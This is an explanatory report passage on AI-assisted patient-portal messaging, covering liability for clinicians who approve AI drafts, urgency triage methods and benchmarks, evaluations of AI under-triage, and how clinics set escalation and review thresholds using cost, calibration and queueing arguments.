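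The claim against the nurse would depend on whether she acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have. "The computer wrote it" is a poor defense here, because she had the patient's own words and could check his medication list, and leaflets for patients describe the danger of dark stools on a blood thinner. Her licensing board could also discipline her, whatever a court decided. The same reasoning would apply to a physician who had approved the draft.

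The clinician's employer would usually be liable for her negligence at work, and it may have been careless itself, perhaps by giving her too many drafts or putting the medication list three clicks away. Many clinics also shape the drafts, and one whose prompt discourages precautionary warnings, as Emory's does, might have to explain why this draft contained none. In Europe, once the AI Act's duties apply, scrutiny of the clinic will also cover how closely the people overseeing a system followed its instructions, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

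The vendor is likely to reply that it sold a draft for a professional to check, and that the professional approved it. The nurse's approval therefore helps the vendor as well as the patient. This defense is weaker if the vendor knew of a fault and didn't disclose it. From January 2027, another California law, SB 503, will require developers of clinical decision support to give clinics a statement of the system's intended uses and its known or reasonably foreseeable risks, along with recommendations for monitoring it. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* notes that developers have generally been unwilling to share such information. These documents could hurt either side in a lawsuit by showing what the vendor disclosed and what the clinic ignored.

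### Does signing shift the blame or make someone look?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that clinician review is moving responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Its example is a thyroid nodule that a specialist judges to be a harmless cyst and an AI tool flags as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons and could face a claim for delayed diagnosis if the software is right. She is also expected to catch the errors of a system whose workings she can't see, while already stretched for time by patient care.

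Unlike in the thyroid case, a clinician can usually discard a portal draft and write her own reply without having to defend the choice. An urgency flag is more like the thyroid nodule, because dismissing it leaves a record that a lawyer can find later. The point about time and attention applies fully here, and experiments with deliberately inserted errors confirm that clinicians sometimes approve faulty drafts.

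The argument for holding the signing clinician responsible is that somebody needs a reason to check. If a nurse could blame the software for whatever she approved, reading carefully would only slow her down. The vendor can't phone the patient to ask what color his stools are, and it has no license to lose. Many clinicians also want the authority to make the final decision, which is hard to claim without accepting responsibility for the consequences. National Nurses United (2026), an American nurses' union, campaigned for a California bill whose sponsor said that most people want their nurse "making the final call".

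This reply is partly persuasive, but it assumes that accountability makes clinicians check drafts, when it may make them avoid reviewing instead. ASHABot's nurse-midwives ignored most requests. They worried about being held accountable, but they were also unpaid, so we can't tell which mattered more. Their case does suggest that giving clinicians more responsibility without more time is a poor way to get careful review.

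The fairest test is whether this reviewer could have found the error with the screen and time she had. The nurse who missed the warfarin probably could have, if her employer gave her time to open the medication list. But if someone had wrongly recorded on that list in March that the patient had stopped taking warfarin, she could have checked the draft against the chart, found that they agreed, and sent it in good faith. Her approval would look the same in the log as a careless one, and blaming her would not correct the list.

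## Sorting incoming messages by urgency

Sorting software largely determines which drafts a nurse opens first, and she can't correct a draft until she opens it. The software searches for fixed warning signs, assigns each message an urgency level, or ranks messages against each other. Any of these methods should identify a message that mentions "crushing chest pain" as urgent. They differ more on borderline messages, such as a refill request from a man on warfarin who also mentions dark stools.

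### Fixed red-flag rules

The clinic lists words and phrases that suggest danger, and the software searches each new message for them. If it finds one, it sends the message straight to a nurse. Better versions allow for misspellings, ignore phrases like "no chest pain" and also check the chart, so that a rule can cover "black stools in a patient who takes a blood thinner".

Staff can read such a rule, see why it missed a message and fix it the same day. But a message either matches the rule or doesn't, so a rule that looks for "black" or "tarry" misses the man who wrote "dark" and leaves his message among the refill requests. The clinic can add "dark", but the next patient may write that his stools look like molasses.

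### Levels of urgency

To build a classifier, clinicians define levels such as "emergency", "same day" and "routine", then label a large set of old messages. A program learns from these examples and estimates the probability of each level for a new message. The clinic then routes the message according to its level.

NYU Langone built its classifier on BERT, an older type of language model that is better suited to sorting text than writing it. According to *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages*, the program looks for wording that suggests a serious problem and flags those messages for the registered nurses who answer much of the portal mail. Newer models can sort messages using written definitions and a few examples. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) tested GPT-4o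 with this approach and with full training, and compared it with two medical versions of BERT. They used messages from Illinois that physicians had labelled.

A classifier has to assign a borderline message to one urgency level. It might classify the man's message as "same day" or "routine", and a small change in his wording could change the result. The nurse also can't tell from the level which of ten "same day" messages to open first.

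A clinic can make the classifier err towards caution, and the triage threshold determines how far. The medical group that treats Kaiser Permanente's members in Southern California set its tool to accept more false alarms for its most serious labels, because missing a message about shortness of breath is worse than checking one unnecessarily, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

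Kaiser's Northern California system classified patient messages in 2023, before large language models took over the task. Much of its value came from diverting "simple" questions about pharmacy hours or refills from physicians' inboxes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente uses AI to redirect 'simple' patient messages from physician inboxes*. The researchers said the system still needed to improve on messages with several labels or none, and that newer models such as GPT-4 might help.

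When a message has several labels, a symptom can be easy to miss alongside a routine request. Kaiser's counts of "emergent" messages show how many the software escalated, not how many of the patients needed urgent care.

### Ranking by comparison

In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) propose comparing pairs of messages instead of labelling each one. They argue that clinics define "urgent" differently, whereas asking which of two patients to see to first is simpler and closer to the decision a nurse makes.

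An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs. For each pair, the software asks a language model whether message B should get attention before message A, then asks again with the two swapped, because their order can affect the answer. The message with the higher probability of "yes" wins and gets one point plus the difference between the two probabilities, so a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The software then sorts the inbox by total points, a method known as sorting by win rate.

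Sorting one inbox this way means asking the model 870 questions. Gatto and colleagues think the delay is acceptable because the software can work while the clinician is seeing patients. The software can also keep old results, so it only has to compare a new message with those already in the inbox.

If a clinic ranks messages, nobody has to decide whether a borderline one counts as "urgent". The man with dark stools would probably come below someone who can't catch her breath and above someone with a stuffy nose. But his place depends on who else wrote that day, so the top message may not be an emergency and the tenth may be one. A clinic that uses ranking therefore still needs a rule or an urgency level that triggers an immediate call.

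Ranking can also leave the least urgent messages, such as a question about a travel vaccine, unanswered indefinitely if more urgent ones keep arriving. Gatto and colleagues suggest factoring in how long a message has waited, since some health systems require a reply within 72 hours, even to minor questions.

### PMR-Bench

To test the idea, the same researchers released PMR-Bench, a collection of 1,569 messages, in January 2026. It includes 1,121 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. Another 388 are real portal messages from a large regional US hospital, each with the patient's diagnoses, medications and demographic details. Experts wrote the remaining 60 and paired them with real, de-identified patient records.

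The team worked with clinicians to define six levels of urgency:

| Level | What the patient needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency care for life-threatening symptoms |
| 2 | Care the same day, for example at an urgent care clinic |
| 3 | A visit within one to three days |
| 4 | A visit at no particular time |
| 5 | Advice on treating the problem at home |
| 6 | No medical attention |

A language model inferred the urgency level of each Reddit post and hospital message from the clinician's reply. A message was a 1 if the clinician replied "You should be seen at the ED immediately" and a 5 if the clinician advised taking a decongestant. For the 60 invented messages, triage nurses and physicians compared the pairs directly.

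The researchers then trained two kinds of model. UrgentSFT learns to answer yes or no when shown a pair. UrgentReward learns to score how much more urgent one message is than another. During training it sees one message that is more urgent than a reference message and one that is less urgent, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between their scores into a probability that the model has them in the right order:

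probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training widens the gap.

The main test was to sort three inboxes, one from each source, with about 30 messages in each. A model scores higher for placing urgent messages near the top and lower for leaving them at the bottom, and a random order averages zero. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 0.48 across the three inboxes. At the same size, UrgentSFT averaged 0.63 and UrgentReward 0.64, which the paper reports as gains of 15 and 16 points. Models this small can run on a hospital's own computers. With only about 30 messages in each inbox, a few misplaced urgent messages could change the scores noticeably.

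The gains were smaller for the comparisons that matter most to a borderline patient. The next table shows how often models picked the more urgent of two real hospital messages, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Four or five levels apart | Two or three levels apart | One level apart | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 88% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
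| UrgentSFT, 8 billion | 92% | 80% | 64% | 74% |
| UrgentReward, 8 billion | 92% | 81% | 63% | 74% |
| UrgentSFT, 27 billion | 92% | 78% | 72% | 77% |

When two messages were one level apart, training improved the small models by only three or four points. Even with messages at least four levels apart, such as an emergency and a cold, the best models were wrong 8% of the time. Sorting by win rate reduces the effect of such errors, because a message that wrongly loses one comparison still has 28 others.

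Ranking did not always beat classification. On the hospital inbox, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 when trained to compare messages and 0.66 when trained to assign urgency levels. On the Reddit inbox, the two approaches scored about the same, at 0.61 and 0.62. A clinic with a working classifier has no strong reason to replace it, although it could use comparisons to order the messages within each level.

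### What a reply can get wrong

Inferring a message's urgency from the clinician's reply takes little effort and captures decisions clinicians made at work. The urgency levels are clearly meaningful, since nearly every model did worse as the levels got closer together. But a reply is an imperfect guide to how urgent the message was.

The clinician may have been wrong. If a doctor told a patient with a bleeding ulcer that iron darkens the stools, the message is scored 5, and a model trained on it learns to rank similar messages near the bottom. The method doesn't check what happened to the patient afterwards.

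Replies also depend on how busy the clinic is. A doctor with a free slot might tell a patient with a fever to come in tomorrow, which makes the message a 3. A fully booked colleague might send the same patient to urgent care, which makes it a 2. On Reddit, the clinicians can't examine anyone or open a chart, which may make them more likely to recommend the emergency department.

Phone calls are probably the biggest obstacle to copying the method. Where staff phone patients with worrying symptoms, as at Emory, the best-handled emergencies would leave no written reply, or only one that reads "as we discussed", so a model trained on replies would have too few examples of them. A clinic could fix this by adding its telephone records to the training data.

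The researchers discarded unclear replies. For the hospital and Reddit test pairs, they kept a pair only if a language model twice judged that the replies made it clear which patient was more urgent. These filters removed many wrong labels but also many borderline cases, so a real inbox is likely to be harder than the benchmark. They included only adults whose symptoms had started recently, so a refill request that mentioned a symptom in its last line might not have qualified.

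### The Mass General Brigham test

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system, tested how well six AI models could identify urgent messages among 1,303 sent through patient portals. GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones (Bruce, 2026, *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*). One model running on local computers matched the cloud services, which matters to hospitals that don't want to send patients' messages to an outside company. The study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, also tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Llama 4, Meta's downloadable model (Yesil, 2026, *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance*).

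Finding all 134 urgent messages is a very good result, though the true miss rate could still be about 2%. But a program that flagged all 1,303 messages would also have missed none, so a clinic should not adopt any of these models without knowing their false alarm rates, which Yesil does not give. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,169 non-urgent messages, nurses would have 58 extra messages to open, which is tolerable. At 30% they would have 351, and they would soon stop treating the flag as a sign of urgency.

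About 10% of the messages in the test were urgent, while Emory's software flags 3% of messages. The difference could come from different definitions of urgency or from how the researchers chose the messages. When urgent messages are rarer, the same false alarm rate produces more false alarms for each urgent message.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, seems to show the opposite. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each of the 60 scenarios was. The researchers then presented each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, and collected 960 responses, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

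AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. TechTarget gave the failure rate for emergencies as 48%, but that is the share the assistant got right. The assistant recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions but did less well with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin) and worsening asthma. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

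The You Can Know Things newsletter article *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* points out that the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed were still in their early stages. Portal messages are also likely to describe early-stage cases, since people rarely message their clinic while having a stroke.

When a scenario included someone who minimized the problem, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). A 5% chance, for example, would rise to about 38%. This finding is directly relevant to messages like the one from the man on warfarin, who plays down his own symptoms by blaming the iron tablets.

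### Newer models on the same cases

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 scenarios to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

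They also found that the 52% is based on only four of the 60 scenarios, the ones with "emergency department now" as their single correct answer. Two were versions of asthma and two were versions of ketoacidosis. Each had 16 variations, which gave 64 responses in total, and 33 of these were too low. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, so ChatGPT Health got most of the ketoacidosis responses right. The strokes and allergic reactions that it recognized apparently aren't counted in the 52%, because the other scenarios accepted more than one urgency level or had a lower level as the correct answer.

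The original test required a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. The newer models answered first in that format, then in ordinary prose to a patient-style message, and finally with a single letter to the same message. This table shows how many of 12 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. Two AI judges rated the prose answers, and the table gives a range where the judges disagreed.

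| Scenario | Original test format | Patient-style message, answer in prose | Patient-style message, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 to 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 to 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

A safety figure that varies between 17% and 50% depending on the answer format is a poor basis for choosing a product. When the models answered in prose, they typically told the ketoacidosis patient to check her glucose and ketones now, be seen today and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judges had to score the main recommendation, so they counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which was a miss.

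The retest weakens the case for treating 52% as the rate at which AI misses emergencies in general, but the models still failed in every format when asthma was presented without measurements. The researchers tested the models directly rather than testing ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. The six models are also no longer the newest.

Instructions also affected accuracy. When the researchers told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient must see someone, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90% of the 60 scenarios right, the best result in the paper. This came from a single run, but a clinic could try the instruction at almost no cost.

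A model's confidence is less useful for sorting messages. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave 112 written psychiatric cases to 15 chatbots and asked how sure they were. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence each time. A clinic that sent only the low-confidence ratings to a nurse would have caught none of those errors.

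### Why vignettes and real inboxes disagree

GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages it was tested on in Boston, while ChatGPT Health missed half of the emergencies it was tested on in New York. The tasks were different, so both results can be right.

ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels and advise the patient directly, so "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" counted as a failure for the asthma patient. The same judgment is less dangerous in a patient portal, where sorting only has to get the message in front of a nurse. A system that flags everything needing care within two days would have flagged the asthma message, and a nurse who read it quickly could have sent the patient to hospital.

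The vignettes also gave exact durations and counted the puffs of an inhaler, and half of them included test results or vital signs. Real patients leave out the important fact, describe sensations indirectly or bury the symptom under a refill request. Vignettes are therefore easier than real messages, but harder in one respect, because the model can't ask anything. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of the prose answers included a direct question to the patient, which a single-turn test can't take into account.

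Test vignettes have fixed answers and can cover emergencies that a clinic sees once a year. A sample of real messages shows how well the software sorts messages from the clinic's own patients, but it may not include rare emergencies such as ketoacidosis. A clinic needs both, and should rely more on its own messages to estimate how many flags its nurses will receive.

### When clinicians disagree

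Every figure above depends on someone's opinion of what was urgent. Gatto and colleagues had two clinicians judge the same 20 pairs of invented messages, and they disagreed on three. The researchers call this strong agreement, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best model chose the same patient as the clinicians in 73% of the invented pairs, and a second clinician might have agreed with some of its "errors".

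The correct urgency is also disputed in the ChatGPT Health scenarios. Fraile Navarro and colleagues weighted a sample of the newer models' answers towards difficult cases, and an independent physician with emergency and telehealth experience reviewed it. On 15 contested answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the official range only six times. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, needed to go to the emergency department immediately. If that doubt is justified, most of the 33 failures were defensible advice.

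Some of this variation is legitimate. Gatto and colleagues note that views of urgency differ by specialty, training, experience and whether a clinic is rural or urban. A clinic two hours from the nearest hospital has good reason to act earlier than one across the street from it. Software trained on another clinic's labels will reproduce that clinic's judgments of urgency. So before a practice tests any product, at least two of its own clinicians should separately label a sample of its messages and settle their disagreements, and the practice should then score the product against those labels.

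The clinicians who compared the invented messages said that when two cases seemed equally urgent, they could often use the patient's record to choose between them. Two of the trained models gained little or nothing from having the record. This may not matter for the man who asked for warfarin by name. But another patient on warfarin might write only that his stools have been dark since the weekend. His message is urgent because he takes warfarin, and that would appear only in his medication list.

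## Setting the threshold

The right triage threshold for a clinic depends mainly on how much worse it is to miss an urgent message than to interrupt a nurse for one that could have waited. But if an overly cautious clinic sets the threshold too low, the message from the man with dark stools will be one of 300 flagged, which may not be much better than leaving it in the ordinary inbox.

### The cost rule

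Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, C_miss the cost of missing an urgent message and C_false the cost of a false alarm. If the clinic leaves the message in the ordinary inbox, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it escalates the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Escalating is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

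*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form, which also accounts for any downsides of correct decisions. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%. A nurse should then open some messages early that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan points out that a bank can likewise have good reason to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

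The threshold depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so nobody has to put an absolute value on the harm of a missed bleed. Clinicians can work out this ratio from a choice they would readily make. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A nurse who would open up to 50 messages early to find one urgent one is using a cut-off of 2%, which makes a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

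Clinicians may set very different thresholds. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe discussions about how likely an ovarian tumor must be to be cancerous before a surgeon chooses the more extensive operation. Clinicians from different countries gave figures from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chose 5% would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, compared with 1.5 at 40%. The acceptable ratio can also differ between patients. A missed bleed is more dangerous for someone on warfarin, which is a reason to use a lower threshold for patients on blood thinners.

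### Two cut-offs for one inbox

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 20 are urgent, and can run its software at either of two cut-offs.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Urgent messages flagged | 18 | 19.6 |
| Urgent messages missed | 2 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 98 | 294 |
| Total flags | 116 | about 314 |

Cut-off B produces 15 false alarms for each urgent message it catches, which sounds tolerable. But the clinic could have had 18 of those catches from cut-off A. Moving from A to B adds 196 false alarms and only 1.6 catches, or about 122 false alarms for each extra catch. If a nurse spends two minutes on each flag, the additional false alarms take 6.5 hours a day. (Two minutes is an assumption, and measured review times vary.)

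If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, A's daily errors are as bad as 298 false alarms (98 plus 2 × 100), and B's are as bad as 334. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the totals are 498 for A and 374 for B. The totals are equal when a miss is about 122 times as bad as a false alarm.

The cost rule leads to the same choice. B flags about 198 messages that A does not, and 1.6 of them (0.8%) are urgent, which is below the 1% cut-off. Some of these messages probably have a more than 1% chance of being urgent, so the best threshold for this clinic may lie between A and B.

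Each extra detection can come with far fewer false alarms. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compared alarm rules on a 24-bed hospital ward. Every ten days, a more sensitive rule detected one more event and raised about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

The clinic should also compare its software with having no software. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a model has to do better than both intervening for everyone and intervening for no one. At a ratio of 100, both A and B pass this test. Flagging nothing is as bad as 2,000 false alarms, and flagging everything is as bad as 980. But moving from B to flagging everything adds 1,715 false alarms per extra catch, so a clinic that thinks a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm should have someone read every message promptly.

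A real tool can fail this comparison. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested triage software on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 8.2% of the messages described a hazard. The researchers had set a target of at least 80% sensitivity for a system in which clinicians review the flagged messages, and two arrangements met it. The first, a simple statistical screen, flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and missed 12 hazards. The second sent clinicians every message that at least two of 13 tools had flagged. It flagged 878 messages per 1,000 and missed 5 hazards.

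The researchers had trained one of the tools to treat a miss as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the errors per 1,000 messages are equivalent to 959 false alarms with the screen, 926 with the two-tool rule and 918 if clinicians read every message. Both arrangements met the target, but by this measure the clinic would do slightly better reading every message.

A minimum sensitivity is therefore a poor way to choose a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues object that a demand for "at least 90% sensitivity" can require very different thresholds, depending on the model's specificity and how common the condition is. In our clinic, a committee that insisted on 95% sensitivity would have to choose B over A, and might never discuss the 122 false alarms.

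### Checking that 1% means 1%

The cost rule works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 of the messages it scores at 1% is urgent. A model can rank messages well without being well calibrated. If a programmer divided every score by 100, the messages would stay in the same order, but almost none would cross a 1% threshold.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British heart disease risk models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which were almost equally good at ranking patients. At the usual cut-off of 20% risk, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham selected 206 because it overestimated the men's risk. A portal tool that overestimated risk to the same degree would nearly double the number of messages flagged for the nurse without ranking them any better.

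The simplest check is to add up a month's scores and compare the total with the number of urgent messages. Our clinic should have about 600 urgent messages in 30 days, so if the scores add up to 1,200, they are on average twice as high as they should be. The next check is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the high scores are too high and the low scores too low, a common result of training a complicated model on too little data. The most informative check is a curve that plots the share of messages that were urgent at each score.

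Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise curve. Our clinic receives 200 urgent messages in ten days, but its staff would have to label about 10,000 messages to find them all. They can't label only the flagged messages, because some urgent ones go unflagged.

Even then, estimates near a 1% cut-off are imprecise. If staff label 1,000 messages that scored about 1% and find ten urgent ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. A clinic that believes it is using a ratio of 100 to 1 may really be using 55 to 1 or 200 to 1. The sample is still large enough to rule out a model whose scores are wrong by a factor of five.

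Errors that large are easy to produce by moving a model between clinics. Suppose a vendor trained its model on messages of which 10% were urgent, as in the Mass General Brigham test, and our clinic has 2%. Elkan shows how to correct the scores, and the correction is simplest in odds (the chance that a message is urgent divided by the chance that it isn't):

new odds = old odds × (odds of urgency in the new clinic / odds of urgency in the training data)

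Here the factor in brackets is about 0.18. A score of 5% therefore corresponds to a true chance of about 1%, so the clinic should set its cut-off at 5% on the vendor's scale. If it used 1% without correcting the scores, it would escalate messages with a true chance as low as 0.2%, which would make sense only if a miss were more than 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

The correction assumes that urgent messages look the same in both places and differ only in number. But patients' wording, illnesses and habits may also differ. Basu and colleagues calibrated their tools on messages from the same network of patients, and the probabilities were still visibly off in the final test. A clinic should therefore repeat the check on its own messages after installation, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

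A clinic can set a threshold without true probabilities if the model's scores rank messages well by urgency. Staff label a sample, sort it by raw score and find the score around which one message in 100 is urgent. This doesn't work for the general-purpose language models in Basu and colleagues' study, which were set up to return only a yes or no for each message. The most sensitive of them, GPT-5.5, flagged 32% of the hazards, and without a score a clinic could not lower the cut-off to catch more.

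### What happens when the queue fills up

The cost rule gives every false alarm the same weight. In a review queue, a false alarm does more harm when the reviewer is busy, because other patients have to wait while the reviewer checks it.

Suppose one nurse can clear 30 flags an hour, with flags arriving at random and some taking longer to review than others. In the standard queueing model, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(30 − arrivals per hour) hours. The last column of the table shows the total waiting time each additional flag adds for all the other messages.

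| Flags per hour | Average time to finish | Waiting added for other messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 29 hours |

These are long-run averages, so a queue that started empty every morning would not reach an hour's delay at 29 flags an hour. Few clinics, however, start Monday with an empty inbox. The pattern is reliable even where the figures are imprecise. A slightly more cautious threshold can use up the remaining capacity of a nurse who is already busy 90% of the time.

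If our clinic's messages arrive evenly over 12 hours, the nurse gets about 10 flags an hour with cut-off A, and an urgent message takes an average of 3 minutes to get through review. With cut-off B, the nurse gets 26 flags an hour and the average rises to 16 minutes. B catches 1.6 more urgent messages than A, but the 18 that A would also catch take an average of 13 minutes longer.

That may still be worthwhile. If an unflagged message waits two days in the ordinary inbox, B saves far more waiting than it causes. But if the nurse has only ten hours for the same work, she receives 31 flags an hour under B, the more cautious setting. That is more than she can clear, so the backlog grows until she goes home, and she is late in reaching nearly every urgent message that B flagged.

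Priority lanes remove most of this delay. The clinic keeps cut-off B but puts the 116 messages that also pass cut-off A in a fast lane. The nurse finishes the message she is working on, then clears the fast lane before returning to the slow one. By the same queueing model, over a 12-hour day a message takes under 5 minutes on average in the fast lane and 22 minutes in the slow lane. The fast lane holds 18 of the 19.6 urgent messages that the software flags. On the overloaded ten-hour day, messages in the fast lane still take only about 5 minutes, and the backlog builds up in the slow lane.

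The drawback of moving some patients up the list is that others wait longer. FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) modelled this for radiology departments in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. The FDA has cleared more than 87 AI products that move suspicious scans up the list, and most look for a single disease. In the researchers' model of brain scans, patients with the targeted diseases waited much less than if the radiologist had read scans in order of arrival, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer.

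Mastrianni and colleagues compared one shared fast lane with a strict ranking of diseases by how quickly each needs treatment. The ranking generally saved more time for patients with the most urgent disease and caused more delay for those with the others. A clinic that gives a fast lane to messages containing "chest pain" or "can't breathe" should expect similar delays for a patient who writes "dark stools". If the rules don't recognize his message, he waits behind every false alarm about chest pain. A nurse should look through the unflagged messages at fixed times, so that nobody's wait depends entirely on the software.

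### A second threshold for the draft

The clinic needs a separate threshold for the risk that a draft is wrong, to stop replies such as one suggesting ibuprofen for a sore knee to a man who takes warfarin. This threshold determines which drafts clinicians check closely against the chart if they approve every reply, or which replies go out unread if the clinic allows that.

The basic rule for setting the threshold comes from research on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when a system should decline to answer. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states it, the system should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining. For a clinic, declining means holding the draft for a clinician. If releasing a harmful draft is 500 times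 as bad as a two-minute review, the clinic should hold any draft with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer always finds the fault. If she finds only half of the harmful faults, each review prevents half as much harm and the break-even point rises to 0.4%. If a clinic's reviewers are careless, it is better to have clinicians write the replies to risky questions without AI drafts than to apply the higher threshold, which would mean reviewing fewer drafts.

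Many clinics would struggle to put a number on the harm a bad draft could do. Franc and colleagues prove that a clinic can start from a different number and reach the same kind of rule, which ranks drafts by expected harm and holds everything above one cut-off for review. The clinic can fix the risk it will accept, such as one harmful reply in 1,000 released unread, and release as many replies as that allows. Or it can fix the share of replies that staffing forces it to release unread, and make the risk among them as low as possible.

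*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of case, on the grounds that a single cut-off is no longer the best choice when the risk estimates contain errors. Its tests used remote-sensing images, but the approach makes sense for a clinic too. If audits show that the software underestimates the risk in drafts about medication, those drafts need a lower cut-off than drafts about test results.

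### When to defer to a person

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this research, describes two situations in which software should hand over a case. One is ambiguity, as when "dark stools" could come from taking iron or from bleeding. More training data may not help, because the missing fact is in the medication list. The other is novelty, when a case is unlike anything in the training data, such as a question about a drug that came out last month.

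The survey also compares places to put the check. A filter that runs before the model answers, such as a list of excluded topics, is simple, and staff can see why it stopped a message. But it runs before there is a draft to check, so it would let the question about the sore knee through. A check that runs after drafting can examine the suggestion of ibuprofen, but it is no more reliable than its measure of confidence in the answer.

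Chow's rule accounts for the software's errors but not the clinician's accuracy. Research on "learning to defer" accounts for both. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with framing this approach. When consulting an expert carries a penalty, the best system defers only if the expert's accuracy exceeds the model's by at least that penalty, as *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains.

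Suppose a clinic requires a nurse's review only where it would raise accuracy by more than five percentage points. It would skip review for refills if drafts are right 96% of the time and nurses 98%, but require it for new symptoms if drafts are right 80% of the time and nurses 95%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A wrong dose of warfarin matters more than a wrong opening time, so the clinic has to weight errors by the harm they could cause.

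Much of the theory also assumes that experts behave consistently and are always available. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) mentions medical triage as a possible use, but notes that its analysis doesn't cover changes in experts' behavior or limits on their availability. Both are normal in a clinic, where a nurse may read less carefully at six in the evening than at nine in the morning.

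*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) does account for reviewers' limited availability. On the social media platforms it studies, software decides whether to remove a post and whether to send it to a human moderator. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds, which send moderators too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng's software sends a post for review only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it would cause, which the software estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, the software did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

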